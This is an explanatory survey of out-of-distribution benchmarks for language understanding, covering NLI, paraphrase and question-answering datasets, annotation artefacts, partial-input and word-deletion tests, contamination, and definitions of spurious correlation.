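# Out-of-distribution benchmarks for language understanding and what they measure

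## What these benchmarks are and the terms they use

An out-of-distribution benchmark for language understanding tests a model on a task it has already learned, using items from a different source than its training examples. Researchers have built many such tests since about 2017 because a language model can score well on an ordinary test by exploiting accidental patterns that the test shares with the training data, and researchers cannot detect this from the score alone.

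The problem is easy to see in natural language inference (NLI), where a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The right answer is entailment. The paper then changes the premise to "The actor was paid by the judge" and keeps the same hypothesis, which makes entailment the wrong answer.

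A system that ignores word order and answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise gets the original item right and the swapped one wrong. Its correct answer on the original item alone doesn't show whether it worked out who paid whom or just matched words.

### Three tasks and four datasets

Much of the research uses the same few English datasets, and the way people made them matters later on.

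The Stanford corpus, SNLI, is the older of the two standard NLI datasets. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. To make its 570,152 sentence pairs, they showed paid online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). About 2,500 workers took part, averaging more than 200 pairs each. A few reused one sentence for many captions, so the researchers warned against this in the instructions.

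The labels depend partly on convention. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking, and Bowman and colleagues used photo captions largely to make that kind of assumption natural. Even so, when they collected four more labels for each of some 57,000 pairs, all five labels agreed in only 58% of cases. (At least three of the five agreed in 98%.)

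In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) kept the writing procedure but changed the premises. Their dataset, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, and its premises come from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and government reports.

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by marking a stretch of text in a given passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD, for which workers wrote 107,785 questions on passages from 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *SQuAD*). One passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a shortcut for this task too. If a question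 calls for a date and the passage contains only one, a model can return that date without using any other information.

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual dataset is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which the question-and-answer site Quora released in 2017. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) reports 404,290 labelled pairs, 36.92% of them duplicates. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, "What are your new year resolutions for 2017?" and "What is your New Year Resolution for 2017?" are labelled duplicates, while two questions about the business models of different websites are not.

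QQP's labels are noisy. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (2023) reports finding no detailed account of how Quora labelled the pairs, and notes that Quora issued a disclaimer about their quality. The Hugging Face copy pairs a question about why Japan imports saltwater taffy with the same question about Austria and labels them "duplicate". This looks like a clear mistake, and it rewards models for matching words.

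### Why a held-out split cannot reveal a shortcut

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the rest. This is an in-distribution test, because the same process produced the training and test items. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test tests the same task on items that a different process produced. Yang and colleagues formally define a test as OOD when P_train ≠ P_test, where P_train and P_test are the probability distributions over input-label pairs from which the training and test items come.

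Taken literally, that definition covers almost any difference, including a new topic, a new writing style or a new proportion of labels. In *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks that includes QQP and MNLI, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) note that QQP's test set has a different mix of labels from its training set. One of the field's standard in-distribution tests is therefore slightly out of distribution by the formal definition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no standard definition of an OOD example. In practice, researchers mostly use the term as Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) do in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, to mean a dataset for the same task with a different origin.

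*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of what goes wrong with in-distribution tests. In its toy example, the researchers trained a small network to tell images of stars from images of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the training data: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. New images with the same layout fit all three rules equally well, so they can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned to classify by position.

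A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in a dataset but is not part of the task, though researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a correlation, so it works on in-distribution data but fails on data where the correlation no longer holds.

A held-out split misses shortcuts when the training and held-out data come from the same distribution P. If r(x) is the answer that a rule r gives to input x, the rule's accuracy is the probability that r(x) = y for a pair (x, y) drawn from P. Any fixed rule therefore has the same expected accuracy on both sets, whatever it relies on. A held-out split does catch memorisation, because a model that has stored its training items has nothing stored for new ones. But the correlation behind a shortcut is present in both sets, so the shortcut works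 equally well on both.

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training examples that support or contradict the word-matching rule, which says that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. They found 2,158 that support it and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time where it applies, and the rate would be roughly the same on a random held-out portion. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can handle these with another crude rule, that a dropped "not" means contradiction. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training examples from which the model could learn that word order matters.

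Changing the source of the text does not always break a correlation, as MNLI illustrates. Its training data covers only five of its ten genres, and its test set has a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM, a strong neural network of the time, scored 72.3% on the matched part and 72.1% on the mismatched part. The network may have learned something that carries over between genres, or it may have learned the workers' habits, since the same pool of people wrote the hypotheses in every genre. McCoy and colleagues suspect that counterexamples to word matching are scarce in any NLI dataset that crowdworkers write this way. But habits can't fully explain the result, because the same network trained on MNLI scored only 60.7% on SNLI, whose hypotheses came from a nearly identical procedure, compared with 86.7% when it was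 trained on SNLI itself. The mismatched genres and SNLI are both OOD tests for the MNLI-trained network, yet they give very different impressions of how well it generalizes.

Some researchers therefore prefer challenge sets, which are OOD tests that target a suspected weakness. Their items are chosen so that the weakness leads to wrong answers, as with the swapped premise about the actor and the judge. Geirhos and colleagues propose that a good OOD test should involve a clear shift, have a well-defined intended solution and be hard for most current models. Pictures of white noise, for example, would be OOD for a network trained on photographs, but they fail the second condition because they have no right answer. The third condition has drawbacks. If people select a test because models fail it, the failure rate is weak evidence of how often the models would fail elsewhere, and the test needs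 replacing as models change.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

All of this assumes that someone knows what the training data were. Whether they do depends on how they test the model.

In fine-tuning, researchers take a pretrained model, which has already learned general regularities of language from a large body of text, and train it further on labelled examples of one task. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model from Google, on MNLI. "Out of distribution" then means that the test data differ from the fine-tuning data. Because the MNLI training set is public, anyone can count the examples that favour word matching and build a test with a different proportion of them. The term covers only the last stage of training, since BERT had already been trained on other text. Pretraining data, fine-tuning data and test data can each differ from the others, so *State-of-the-art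 generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of the field, sorts studies by where the shift lies.

Prompting has no such last stage. The researcher describes the task to a general model in ordinary words, perhaps with a few solved examples, and reads the model's answer. Researchers still use the old datasets to test general models. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, draws on SNLI and MNLI to study how large language models perform on NLI. But Yang and colleagues observe that OOD examples are hard to define for these models because developers do not publish the pretraining corpora. SNLI and MNLI have also been free to download for years, so their items may be in the training text, which researchers call contamination.

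Each of the workarounds has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues describe using artificial data, or data collected after a model's training ended, which for the early ChatGPT meant after 2021. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a more drastic solution. The researchers used a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of stories written by GPT-4. The corpus should contain no typing errors, so typos are more or less guaranteed to be new to the model. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words in the test stories. However, this clean case involves only a toy model, and nobody can repeat the procedure on a commercial one.

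A good OOD score is ambiguous for a general model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model may look robust because the benchmark resembles something in its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes. This problem affects challenge sets less than other OOD tests, because a model that answers "entailment" to the swapped premise is wrong whatever its pretraining data contained. McCoy and colleagues explained such errors by counting examples in the MNLI training set, but nobody can do this for a general model's training set.

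### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a model uses a given shortcut and whether it will perform well on new data are separate questions. Papers often infer the answer to one from the answer to the other, but QQP provides a case where this inference fails.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found that Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains only about 1,000 pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and that 80% of these are paraphrases. So they built PAWS, a challenge set of pairs with high word overlap, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT, fine-tuned on QQP, scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs drawn from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored about the same, which is strong evidence that BERT relied on word overlap.

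The harm from relying on word overlap depends on how often the new data contain pairs that break this shortcut. About 200 of QQP's roughly 400,000 question pairs have identical words but different meanings. If the questions people send to Quora resemble QQP, a model that gets all of these pairs wrong loses about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, too little for users to notice. The same weakness could cause serious problems on a site that sells flights, where swapping the origin and destination changes the request.

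An OOD score also doesn't reliably show whether a model uses shortcuts. A model that avoids every known shortcut can still do badly on medical notes because it has not learned the vocabulary. A model that relies on a shortcut can do well on an OOD dataset if the dataset contains the same shortcut as the training data. Štefánik and colleagues found that such shared shortcuts are common in question answering.

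For NLI, the question about new data may not have an answer until somebody names an application. Nobody receives a stream of premises and hypotheses the way Quora receives a stream of questions, some of them duplicates. Wang and colleagues wrote that NLI has "no natural input distribution", so they did not expect scores on the hand-made NLI examples that accompany GLUE to reflect performance in downstream applications. They offered the examples as a tool for analysing errors.

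The evidence on these questions falls into the following kinds, in the order in which they follow:

- tests that hide or scramble part of the input, to see whether what remains still gives the answer away;
- challenge sets against a named shortcut, such as word overlap;
- small edits to existing test items, most of which change the correct answer;
- items that people wrote in order to fool a model;
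- test data from other sources, such as a different website or genre;
- retraining experiments and measurements inside models, which look for the shortcut more directly;
- comparisons between benchmarks, to see whether they rank models alike.

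## Tests that hide or scramble part of the input

A simple way to look for shortcuts is to remove part of the input that the task requires and measure the remaining accuracy. In NLI, the obvious part to remove is the premise. The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" has no correct label without a premise, so a model that sees only hypotheses should do no better than one that always predicts the most common label. If it does better, something in the hypotheses helps predict the labels. Researchers call such a model a partial-input baseline or, in NLI, a hypothesis-only baseline.

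### Answering without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText on only the hypotheses and their labels. fastText is an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It got 67.0% right on the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI it got 53.9% on the matched part and 52.3% on the mismatched part, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

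In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same test with a neural network that reads words in order. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, barely more than fastText, which suggests that most of the clues to the label are in individual words.

These percentages include lucky guesses. Suppose that cues reveal the labels of a share f of the SNLI items and that the classifier guesses the rest with 34.3% accuracy. Then 0.67 = f + 0.343(1 − f), which makes f about 0.50. The same calculation for matched MNLI gives about 0.29. This is only a rough correction because real cues vary in how strongly they predict the label, but it lowers the "two thirds" people often quote for SNLI to about half.

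To find words that give away the label, Poliak and colleagues computed p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w), the share of word w's occurrences that are in examples with label l. In their SNLI count, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". For "tall", 93% of 44 occurrences were in neutral examples, and for "instrument", 90% of 20 were in entailment examples.

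In the counts by Poliak and colleagues, about 90% of the uses of "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" in SNLI are in contradictions. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) reverse this in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, writing that 90% of SNLI's contradictions contain a form of "sleep". Most contradictions contain no such word, and Gururangan and colleagues note that even the words that best predict a label are not very frequent.

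Gururangan and colleagues trace the words to the workers' habits. A worker who needs a true sentence about a photo can make the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a sentence that might be true, the worker can easily add a detail or a purpose, such as selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For a false one, the worker can negate something or say that the people in the photo are sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

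Annotators may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. The sample answers about the two dogs called them "animals" and added a purpose, and both patterns are common in the dataset. Length is also a clue to the label, because adding details makes a sentence longer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

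Programs that generate data can introduce artefacts, as crowdworkers do. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six of them their model did better than always guessing the most common label. A program created one of the six, FN+, by swapping words in existing sentences, and bad swaps often left the sentence ungrammatical. The model had probably learned to spot ungrammatical sentences, since only 20% of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled "not entailed" were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled "entailed".

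### The hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to split each test set into an "easy" subset, which it labelled correctly without the premise, and a "hard" subset containing the rest. They then trained three strong NLI networks on the ordinary training data and tested them on both subsets. ESIM, which also appeared in the comparison of MNLI's genres above, scored 92.6% on easy SNLI and 71.3% on hard SNLI. On matched MNLI, it scored 86.2% on the easy items and 59.3% on the hard ones. The best of the three networks scored only slightly higher on the hard items, with 72.7% on SNLI and 64.1% on matched MNLI.

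The same workers wrote the hard subsets, but these subsets are still out of distribution in the formal sense because selecting items by whether a cue works changes how cues relate to labels. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the networks "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

The gap between the easy and hard subsets probably has more than one cause. Wrong and debatable labels tend to collect in the hard subset. If somebody mislabels a "nobody" sentence as an entailment, for example, the classifier will disagree with the label and the item will count as hard. SNLI has many debatable items, as its makers' own checks showed. A network that copied the classifier's answers would score exactly zero on the hard subset, so ESIM's 71.3% means that it got most of these items right in some other way, presumably by using the premise.

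Training only on hard items doesn't solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a new artefact. Easy items also contain things a model ought to learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

### Deleting and shuffling words

Hiding the premise reveals only cues in the hypothesis. In a 2021 paper, Talman and colleagues deleted every word of one class, such as all nouns or all verbs, from both sentences. BERT, fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI, scored 83.7% on intact items and 69.8% on items without nouns. When they removed the nouns from the training data too, it scored 73.4%.

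With the nouns deleted, BERT correctly answered "neutral" for the premise "In the other, the beat the." and the hypothesis "The are a better." It is hard to see how anyone could do this by understanding the sentences. But BERT also answered "contradiction" for "To be sure, not all are." and "Every single is a.", and a person might well do the same, because "not all" clashes with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. So accuracy after deletion reflects both artefacts and meaning that survived the deletion.

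The same ambiguity affects other tasks. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) repeated the deletions on eight of the nine GLUE tasks with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Accuracy at telling praise from criticism in film reviews fell only from 94.6% to 87.3% without nouns. This is unsurprising, since "an unclassifiably awful in - and." is still plainly negative.

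The result for Quora Question Pairs is more troubling because two questions can differ only in a noun, like the pair about taffy in Japan and Austria, yet RoBERTa could usually match the labels without nouns. It scored 84.2% when trained and tested on questions with the nouns removed, compared with 91.3% on intact questions. Always answering "not a duplicate" would score about 63%, given the mix of labels in the full dataset.

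Shuffling tests keep the words of an input but change their order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) randomly reordered each MNLI test item 100 times, leaving no word in its original position. One premise became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". Its hypothesis, about boats near bars and restaurants, was scrambled too, but RoBERTa still gave the right answer, entailment.

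The paper's best-known number is that 98.7% of MNLI items have at least one reordering that gets the right label, compared with RoBERTa's accuracy of 90.6% on intact items. The 98.7% is not an accuracy on shuffled text, because a model that picked one of three labels at random would be right at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − (2/3)^100, which is practically 1. Picking out the successful reordering also requires already knowing the right label. A better measure from the same paper is the share of an item's reorderings that get the right label. For items that a model got right in their original order, that share would be 100% if the model ignored word order and about a third if it guessed. Sinha and colleagues report that the models they tested behaved most like ones that ignore order, though not exactly like them.

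A model may lose little accuracy on MNLI by ignoring word order, because doing so gives the wrong answer on so few training examples. Talman and colleagues got a different result in their 2021 paper when they shuffled the words in ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model. In the first of its three rounds, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers took this, and a large drop when they deleted the nouns, as evidence that ANLI is the better benchmark.

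### The same tests on large language models

In all these experiments, the models had trained on the benchmark's own examples or similar ones, so they could have learned its cues. A general model that is only given a prompt has not had this training, but it may have seen the test items during pretraining. If it still labels an item correctly after the nouns are removed, it could be using a cue or remembering the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate these explanations by testing eight large language models and several fine-tuned BERT-style models.

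They began by repeating the older experiments, and their MNLI scores came within 0.6 points of the published ones. They also found an error in the 2022 paper, which reported that RoBERTa fell to 47.3% on RTE, a small entailment dataset, after training without nouns. That is exactly the share of entailments in the test data, so the model had probably given the same answer to every example. The repeat runs averaged 62.9%.

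To compare tests of different difficulty, they measured how much of a model's above-chance performance survives:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert is the score after the change, and c is the score from guessing. R is 100 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it falls to chance. Counting only the points lost can mislead. In the 2021 experiments, deleting nouns lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 13.9 points and RoBERTa's score on ANLI's third round by a similar 12.0 points. However, BERT kept 72% of its above-chance performance, while RoBERTa, which had started at only 44.4%, ended slightly below chance.

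The formula needs one correction first, because damaged text makes language models favour a single answer. Suppose that deleting the nouns raises a model's score for "neutral" by the same large amount on every item. The model may still score "entailment" higher on entailed pairs than on other pairs, so its scores still distinguish the two. But "neutral" now gets the highest score on every item, and accuracy drops to a third. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, gave the same answer to 96% of noun-free MNLI items.

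Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore averaged each answer's score over all items with the same kind of damage and subtracted that average before picking the highest-scoring answer. They call the result centred accuracy. The adjustment does not use the correct labels. It suits MNLI well because the three labels are about equally common there, but it would be less suitable for a dataset where some labels are much more common than others.

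GPT-4o, for example, scored 81.5% on intact MNLI items. Removing the nouns lowered its raw accuracy by 28.2 points but its centred accuracy by 20.9, to about 60.6%. With chance at 33.3%, R = 100 × (60.6 − 33.3) / (81.5 − 33.3) = 100 × 27.3 / 48.2, or about 57. (The paper gives 56, probably because 81.5% is a raw score and the paper's calculation uses the centred score.) The raw drop would have given about 41. Centring raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R from 22 to 49.

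The table shows R after noun deletion. The two right-hand columns are for new items that the researchers made to rule out memorisation.

| System | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
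| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 (raw accuracy) | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning, raw accuracy) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, were nearly equal on MNLI. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest MNLI figure, but its true figure may be higher because the researchers had no access to its answer scores and so could not correct them.

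Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception, scoring 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning might help a model reconstruct the missing words, but the evidence is from one model on 400 items per task, again without the correction for answer bias.

ANLI's items may depend more on specific facts than MNLI's, so the contrast between the two doesn't prove that cues are responsible. When the researchers deleted only the numerals, the open models kept 96–98% on MNLI but 65–71% on ANLI, so deletion seems to remove more of the information a reader needs in ANLI.

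### Memory or cues

If memory explained the results, models should do better on damaged items whose text they had seen before. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, the opposite of what memorization would produce. They found only 1–4% of the long hypotheses from either dataset.

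They then compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they hadn't, across four open models, several datasets and five kinds of damage. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. MNLI didn't stand out in two indirect checks either, which measured how well models guess a masked word and the probability they assign to an item's rarest words. These methods wouldn't detect a paraphrased copy of a benchmark, and nobody outside the companies can run the search for GPT-4o or Grok.

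The new items avoid this problem. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia pages created after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs whose labels matched the intended ones. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues, plus 52 pairs from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

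When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. They also tried deleting everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never". The order then reversed in all seven models tested this way, with 42–59% of performance kept on MNLI-style items and 62–74% on cue-free ones. This reversal is the study's best evidence that the advantage came from negation words, because MNLI-style items should have kept their advantage if they were just easier to reconstruct.

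The experiment is small, though. Most items had a single annotator, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, which could change the effect of deleting words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap with nouns removed is only four percentage points. The MNLI-style items also seem to exaggerate MNLI's cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right, compared with 54.3% on MNLI.

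The evidence for MNLI itself is more mixed. When nouns were removed, Qwen and both OLMo models lost less accuracy on items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the other items, as the cue explanation predicts. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the solvable items than on the others. The study makes a good case that language models can exploit these cues and that memory isn't needed to explain the pattern, but it doesn't establish how the commercial models get damaged MNLI items right.

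### Whether models use the cues

We can't infer that models use a shortcut just because it would solve the dataset they were trained on. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, makes a similar inference when he reads the 2021 deletion results as a sign that BERT relies mainly on surface patterns and statistical cues. But the experiment shows what BERT does when the nouns are missing, and BERT might still use them when they are present.

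Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether NLI models ignore context. They started from SNLI items that a simple model could label, either from the hypothesis alone or from the unordered words of both sentences. They then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis as it was. In one item the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise has the girl walking an ox in a green field, and the new one has her riding it through the Sahara, which turns a contradiction into an entailment. A model that looks only at the hypothesis must give the same answer both times, so if it got the original right, it will get the edited version wrong.

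RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, so it clearly used the premise. A classifier given the words of both sentences without their order got 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 items from a related task, in which a model must classify new information as strengthening or weakening a hypothesis, and RoBERTa got about 75% of those right. They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, but not proof.

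The paper's title slightly overstates this result. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, so its accuracy fell by about 18 points on the edited examples. It did worst on items whose label changed from neutral to entailment, getting only 42% right. One plausible reason is that neutral hypotheses contain added detail that signals "neutral", which biased the model towards its old answer. A later study of more tasks, datasets and prompted models, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models rely on partial input and that how much they do so depends on the task and the data.

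So a model can use the premise and still be influenced by the hypothesis, which also fits ESIM's scores on the easy and hard subsets. Newer models seem able to answer correctly without the cues when the text is intact. The eight language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested got 93–98% of the undamaged cue-free items right, though these were fairly easy because the researchers had dropped any that the volunteers disputed.

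### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

A dataset may also contain artefacts that a low-scoring partial-input baseline didn't detect. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber made this point in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (2019), which Srikanth and Rudinger cite for it.

A cue can depend on both sentences together. For example, half of the premises and half of the hypotheses in a dataset might end with a full stop, with a pair being an entailment exactly when both sentences end the same way. Neither sentence alone would reveal anything about the label, so every partial-input baseline would fail, but a model that saw both could get a perfect score by comparing the punctuation. Word overlap is a more realistic example. A model can't measure the overlap between two Quora questions when one is hidden, so a partial-input baseline would miss the shortcut that PAWS exposed.

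A baseline can also score poorly because the classifier is too weak. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on DPR, a dataset about what pronouns refer to. For the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient", one hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". This hypothesis repeats nearly all of the premise, so a person could judge it without seeing the premise. The model scored 49.95%, no better than guessing, because it lacked the knowledge needed for that judgement. A stronger model might do much better on the same hypotheses, so a dataset that passes this check one year can fail it later.

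### Cues or knowledge

A person would solve the DPR item by knowing something about dogs, which is a legitimate way to solve it. Such knowledge also makes successful baselines harder to interpret. Poliak and colleagues' model scored 86.6% on SPR, a dataset with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and beat the best published system, which had access to the premises. The model had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't, which is also true outside the dataset.

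Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a similar case in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. On the yes/no questions, language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence. A simple classifier trained on the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording of the questions probably didn't give away the answers. The models most likely relied on biomedical knowledge from training, in which case a high score on BioASQ doesn't show that a model can read the evidence.

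Multiple-choice tests raise the same issue when researchers hide the question and show only the options. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other items are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. They consider picking the odd one out a problem, and guessing the question much less of one.

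Their tool is meant to tell these apart. It prompts three language models to choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model compares the guess with the real question, and the tool flags the item if the answer was right but the guessed question was wrong. When GPT-5 made this comparison, its verdicts agreed with human verdicts on 82% of the test items. Calling every item sound would have given 64% agreement.

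The rule probably also flags some sound items. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time and is unlikely to reconstruct the question, so the rule can't distinguish a lucky guess from a shortcut. Excusing a model that does reconstruct the question is also debatable. Such a model has shown some knowledge of recycling, but a reading comprehension test is supposed to check whether it can read the question.

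## Theories of which correlations are spurious

The model that had learned that experts are sentient was using a correlation between a word and a label, and whether that correlation is spurious depends on the definition. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, as when both have a common cause. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 machine learning papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or isn't one a person would use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

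The reasons for treating a correlation as spurious or genuine can conflict, even for ordinary words. In film reviews, "amazing" usually goes with praise, but "not amazing" is negative. In NLI, "not" in the hypothesis goes with contradiction, partly because of crowdworkers' writing habits and partly because negating a true sentence makes it false. To interpret a text correctly, a model has to use these words together with their context.

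### Every single-word correlation

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for the strictest position, that every correlation between a single simple feature and the label in a language understanding task is spurious. Let x_i be 1 if a text contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the label. A task is a competency problem if p(y | x_i) is uniform for every i. Knowing whether the text contains a given word then leaves all the labels equally likely (1/3 each in NLI), so only combinations of words carry information about the label.

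Gardner and colleagues argue that a competent speaker knows "amazing" can occur in negated or sarcastic sentences and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The word occurs mostly in praise because of how people write film reviews, not because of how words combine into meanings. They accept that someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the correlation. But they argue that if a model can pass a test by spotting "amazing", the test doesn't show that the model understands language.

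Human writers don't produce perfectly balanced data, and the paper includes a simple model of why. Suppose a writer draws candidate reviews from a balanced source. Whenever a candidate contains "amazing" but is negative, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws another. Half of the candidates with "amazing" are positive, and the writer keeps all of these. The other half are negative, and the writer keeps a share 1 − r of them. Among the reviews with "amazing" that end up in the dataset, the share of positive ones is

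p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

Replacement reviews go through the same filter, so they don't change this share, p. It is 0.5 if the writer has no bias and 1 if the writer rejects every negative review containing "amazing". A writer who rejects one in five of them (r = 0.2) produces p = 1/1.8, or about 0.556. Gardner and colleagues believe only that the results look similar to what people produce, not that people literally work this way.

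To detect such a bias, they use a standard test of whether an observed share differs from the balanced one by more than chance:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the observed share of those occurrences that have the label, and p0 is the share expected without bias. With p̂ = 0.556 and p0 = 0.5, z is about 0.111 × √n, which is 1.1 for 100 occurrences, 3.5 for 1,000 and 11.1 for 10,000. Chance alone produces a z above 2.3 about 1% of the time, so this bias can't be distinguished from chance at 100 occurrences but is clear at 1,000. Testing a whole vocabulary requires a stricter threshold, because some words will look biased by chance. For 28,000 words, the correction that Gardner and colleagues use raises the threshold to about 5, and this writer's "amazing" would reach that after about 2,000 occurrences.

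Larger datasets therefore reveal more artefacts, even though collecting more data from the same writers leaves their bias unchanged. A shortcut with a very high z can still be weak. A model that answered "positive" whenever it saw "amazing" would be right on only 55.6% of the reviews containing that word, however many there were.

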